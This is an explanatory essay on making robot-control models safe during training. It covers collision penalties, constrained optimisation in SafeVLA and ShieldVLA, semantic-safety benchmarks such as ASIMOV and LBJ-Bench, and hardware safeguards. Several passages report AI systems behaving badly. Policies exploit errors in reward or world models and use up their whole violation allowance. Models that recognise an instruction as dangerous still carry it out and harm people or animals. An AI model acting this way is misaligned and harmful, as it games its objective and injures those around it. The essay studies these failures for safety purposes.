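Training takes so many attempts that rare accidents become likely. A policy that breaks something once in 100 attempts would do so about 50 times in a run as long as the drawer experiment's, which took 5,040 attempts. Accidents can also end the work early. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a frontier model controlled a robot's gripper directly. The evaluators stopped the real-robot tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

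### How developers reduce the risk during training

Learning from recordings is the safest option during training because the robot doesn't move. But it has to move when someone tests the new policy, and it may then behave in ways that no recording contains. Recordings of accidents are also scarce, as Tian and colleagues point out.

When a robot practises, an operator can watch and take over, as in HAPO and RECAP. This works better for slow mistakes, such as a peg drifting out of line, than for fast ones, because an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in the half second a person may need to react. The experiments with both methods measured task performance, not how many accidents the operators prevented.

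Robots can crash in simulators without consequence, partly because simulators leave out the damage. LBJ-Bench, a household safety test from *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses a simulator that has no fire, heat or breakage. A program can record that a tissue box is resting on a lit burner, but the box never burns, so someone has to list the dangerous situations in advance.

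A policy can also practise in a learned world model, which predicts the camera images that would follow from a sequence of actions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA on such predictions, estimating progress from the predicted images and collision risk from the world model's internal representation of the scene. The robot doesn't move during this training, so a predicted collision harms nobody. But a world model trained on few collisions may fail to predict them, and the policy could then learn to exploit that error, much as it exploits errors in a reward model.

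Limits on speed and force make the remaining accidents milder. The energy of a moving arm is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so an arm with four kilograms of moving mass carries 2 joules at one metre per second and 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. The operator also has four times as long to react. However, the robot practises more slowly, which matters when robot time is already scarce.

### Why a penalty puts a price on harm

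Subtracting points for collisions fails to discourage them when the penalty is smaller than the reward gained by working faster. Suppose a fast attempt at clearing a table scores 5.0 but loses 2.0 points for a collision, while a careful attempt scores 2.5. The fast attempt still totals 3.0, so the algorithm reinforces the behavior that led to the collision.

A penalty of 3.0 would reverse the order, but only for these numbers. If the fast attempt causes a collision one time in ten, a penalty of 3.0 lowers its average from 5.0 to 4.7. The penalty would have to exceed 25 for the careful attempt to score higher. A designer would need to know the rewards and accident rates in advance to choose the right penalty, and both change as the policy learns.

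A reward model fitted to overall comparisons also contains a penalty for collisions, but nobody chose its size. The size depends on how often the clips showed a collision and how consistently people preferred the careful clip.

For some kinds of wear, a price is reasonable. Li and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning made OpenVLA's movements jerkier, proposed the reward

$$R = I_{\text{success}}\,(1 - 0.2\,j)$$

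where $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $j$ is the average jerk. In simulation, this made movement 13.8% smoother than reinforcement learning on success alone. But a success with a jerk of 2 still earns 0.6, and a perfectly smooth failure earns nothing. That ordering may be acceptable for motor wear. With collisions in place of jerk, the robot would learn that finishing the task is worth hitting someone.

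### Setting a limit instead

The alternative is to count harm separately and limit it:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

$J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ is the expected total cost (for example, the average number of collisions per attempt), and $d$ is the limit. The usual way to enforce the limit is with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \big[\,J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

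For any given $\lambda$, this is again a reward with a penalty. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while collisions exceed the limit and falls while they stay below it, so the designer chooses how much harm to allow instead of guessing its price.

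In the table-clearing example with $d = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and a starting penalty of 2.0, the robot is fast at first. If every fast attempt causes one collision, the penalty rises by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 per update, to 2.45 and then 2.90. The careful attempt now scores better, so the robot switches to it and the collisions stop. The penalty then falls by 0.05 per update until it drops below 2.5, when the fast attempt scores better again. From then on, the robot is fast in one update out of ten, which is exactly the permitted rate of collisions.

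Real policies change more gradually, but the result can be similar. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that in two simulated settings, a policy trained with a multiplier always ended up committing as many violations as were permitted. If breaking the rules helps with the task, training favors a policy that uses the whole allowance.

A limit on expected cost also permits rare harm. With a limit of 0.01 serious collisions per attempt, a robot that does 20 jobs a day may average one every five days. Over the same number of attempts, ten collisions with a cost of 1 each give the same average as one accident with a cost of 10. A limit close to zero is hard to check, because showing with 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 attempts without an accident.

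### SafeVLA

The best-known use of such a limit on a VLA is SafeVLA. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained simulated mobile robots to find objects, pick them up, or do both in turn. The scenes came from a collection of 150,000 computer-generated interiors. Programmed rules added a cost of 1 for violations of five kinds:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in tight corners
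- hitting something that the robot had seen earlier but that was now out of view
- damaging fragile objects next to the target
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

The researchers compared their constrained training with reinforcement learning on the task alone and with a version that subtracted the costs from the reward.

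| Training | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Find and pick up: success | Find and pick up: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| Costs subtracted from reward | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| Limit on cost | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

The limit reduced the total cost across the three tasks by 84% without lowering success. The penalty reduced cost less, lowered success on two tasks and didn't help on the third. That comparison used only one set of penalties, but Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalties, and none that met the limit matched the adjustable multiplier's success rate.

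The constrained policy was also safer on impossible tasks, with an average cost of 2.2, while the policy trained on the task alone kept colliding and averaged 71.7.

These are large improvements, but the policy still incurred some cost. The researchers set the limit at 20% of the cost that the task-only policy had settled at, and the average attempt at the longest task still had a cost of eight. The result also depends on training among hazards. When the same algorithm was trained in single rooms without the hazardous arrangements, the robot's cost at finding objects was 5.0 instead of 1.9.

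None of the five rules concerns hitting a person. The real-world evidence is a demonstration in which a two-armed robot picked up objects and avoided obstacles. The demonstration provides videos but no accident rates.

### A successor that looks ahead

ShieldVLA, by Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, tries to avoid trading reward against harm altogether. It starts from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive when situation $s$ is safe and negative when it breaks a rule. A second network then estimates

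$$V(s) = \max_\pi\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

which is the worst margin still to come if the robot behaves as safely as possible from now on. Suppose an arm is 10 centimetres from a glass, needs 15 centimetres to stop and has no room to swerve. The margin is positive now, but $V$ is already negative because no action can prevent the collision.

During training, the policy learns from the task reward alone where the robot's usual action is estimated to be safe. Where the action is estimated to be unsafe, the policy learns only to get back to safety, so no amount of reward can make up for the danger. On a simulated wheeled robot, this method had a success rate of 54% and a safety cost of 6.9, compared with 33% and 7.8 when the same safety estimate was used as an adjustable penalty.

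Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA's method in five simulated settings, counting an attempt as successful only if it reached the goal without a violation. On SafeVLA's own find-and-pick-up task, ShieldVLA succeeded in 49% of attempts, compared with 34% for SafeVLA's method. For a Franka arm reaching past an obstacle, ShieldVLA raised success from 34% to 45% and reduced the cost from 13.4 to 3.5. Across the five settings, success rose by an average of 13 percentage points. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the figures in their table work out at 47% if each setting counts equally and 55% if the costs are added together.

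More than half of the arm's attempts therefore still failed or broke a safety rule. The safety margin is also a learned estimate. A VLM rates each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, and a program calibrates the ratings using one label per attempt that records whether anything unsafe happened. The system treats a hazard as safe if the VLM overlooks it or the camera can't show it. The system has not yet been tested on physical robots.

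### Asking people about safety

SafeVLA's rules work because the simulator records every object and contact. A real kitchen has no such record, but people can help by judging safety as a separate quality, as freeform preference learning allows. They can recognise harm that nobody wrote a rule for. Torne and colleagues mention movements that point a knife towards someone, which a collision counter would not register. People can also object to a near miss before similar behaviour causes an accident.

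Separate judgements of safety could supply the cost function in a constrained method. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji et al., 2025) did this for models that answer questions about images, collecting one set of preferences for helpfulness and another for safety. Constrained training on both improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. The experiments did not cover robot movement.

However, comparisons alone can't set the limit, because they only rank attempts. If one robot swings a knife past a child at 10 centimetres and another at 20, the second is better, but neither is acceptable. For the same reason, comparisons leave the zero of a fitted reward undetermined. A developer also has to ask whether each attempt was safe enough to allow, and decide what to do when people disagree.

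### Recognising a task that nobody should do

All of these methods are designed to make the robot do a task safely, and they assume that it should do the task at all. But some instructions, such as closing a microwave door while a cat is in the way, are dangerous however well the robot carries them out. Roboticists call the common sense needed to recognize such instructions semantic safety.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, introduced with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests semantic safety with questions about images and written scenarios. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines the score as the share of answers that match people's safety judgements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a second version, which draws on hospital injury reports. In one scenario, a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to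 identify the likely injury and judge how severe it is and whether a proposed action would reduce the risk. In other questions, the model has to find the last moment in a video when someone could have prevented the injury, or decide which objects the robot may lift under a given weight limit.

Such tests cover accidents that no developer could ethically stage for people to compare. But a model that answers correctly may still act unsafely. In LBJ-Bench, Chang and colleagues gave 12 VLMs instructions and control of a simulated arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. They also asked each model, without letting it act, whether carrying out the same instructions would be risky.

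| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger when acting | Caused harm when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

An attempt counts as harmful if the simulation reaches a dangerous arrangement, such as a door hitting a cat. In about half of the harmful attempts, the model's written thoughts never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the rate of harm across all 12 models from 37.4% to 30.4%, so part of the problem is that they don't apply what they know while they act.

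The eight VLAs in the test almost never stopped. They caused less harm than most of the VLMs mainly because they couldn't do the tasks. Fine-tuning π0.5 on harmless demonstrations with the same kinds of objects raised its rate of harm from 19.0% to 34.6%. Another version of π0.5, with safety training, caused harm in 20.9% of attempts.

The usual training data don't teach a vision-language-action model (VLA) to refuse, because every demonstration shows somebody carrying out the instruction. Human comparisons could help if one clip showed a robot closing a door on a cat, as instructed, and the other showed it standing still. Most people would prefer the robot to stand still, but a score for task progress would be higher for closing the door.

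Google DeepMind's newest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing what a robot does. It measures four abilities in a model directing a robot: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, withholding tasks that the VLA probably can't do, and asking for human help when an instruction or scene is unclear. These measurements don't show how gently the robot sets down a glass, which people can often judge immediately by comparing two clips.

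### Safeguards below the policy

A separate controller can check each command before it reaches the motors. It might cap the speed, cut the power when the measured force is too high, or block a movement that would cause a collision. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer of explicit safety constraints to a VLA while it runs, without retraining it. The controller enforces such limits regardless of how much reward the policy would get for exceeding them. With a force sensor, it can also detect excessive force that people comparing videos can't see.

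The controller has to be fast. If a person and a robot move towards each other, the distance they need is

$$D = (v_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{robot}})\,t + b$$

where $t$ is the delay before the robot starts to brake and $b$ is the distance the two cover while it brakes. With a person walking at 1.5 metres per second and an arm moving at 1 metre per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds uses up 25 centimetres, and a delay of one second uses up 2.5 metres. That is more space than many kitchens have.

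*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's new VLM for directing robots successfully halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. However, the same model's estimates of when an event happened in a video were off by 0.96 seconds on average. This error isn't the model's reaction time, but it suggests that the model's timing is too coarse for a final safeguard, which is one reason not to leave stopping to a VLM.

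Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes combining traditional physical safety measures with safeguards in the AI. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5's ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including those where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which seems to rule out many household tasks.

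Industrial safety standards set requirements for a robot regardless of which policy controls it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* cites two from the International Organization for Standardization: ISO 10218-1:2025, for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066:2016, for collaborative robots, which work near people. According to Parada, a key requirement of the collaborative standards is that the robot stop safely when someone comes too close. The 2025 report describes implementing the standards' practices as ongoing work, which does not establish that the robots conform to them.

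A robot can stay within every limit on speed, force and distance and still do harm. LBJ-Bench includes tasks in which the arm puts closed medicine bottles or cleaning products next to food or within reach of a baby. The VLMs refused only 6.7% of these attempts and produced the dangerous arrangement in 61.1%. A force limit would not have stopped any of them, since the arm only has to put down a bottle. To prevent this kind of harm, a person or a model that applies its knowledge while acting has to judge the scene.

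### What failure costs now

The last of the six conditions is that failures during training have minor consequences and can be reversed. This still holds in a simulator or a world model, and while a policy learns from recordings. It stops holding once the robot practises on hardware near anything valuable or anyone who could get hurt. Developers can partly restore it by using plastic cups, low speeds, an operator and an empty room, but not for a robot working in someone's home, where nobody resets the scene and the first serious mistake may be permanent.

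Developers should fix the limits on speed, force and distance before the robot starts to practise, and enforce them with a controller that training can't change. The robot can then learn from human comparisons which of the permitted movements people prefer. Developers should first test a policy trained in simulation on cheap objects with no one within the robot's reach, and count near misses as well as accidents before they let it work beside people.
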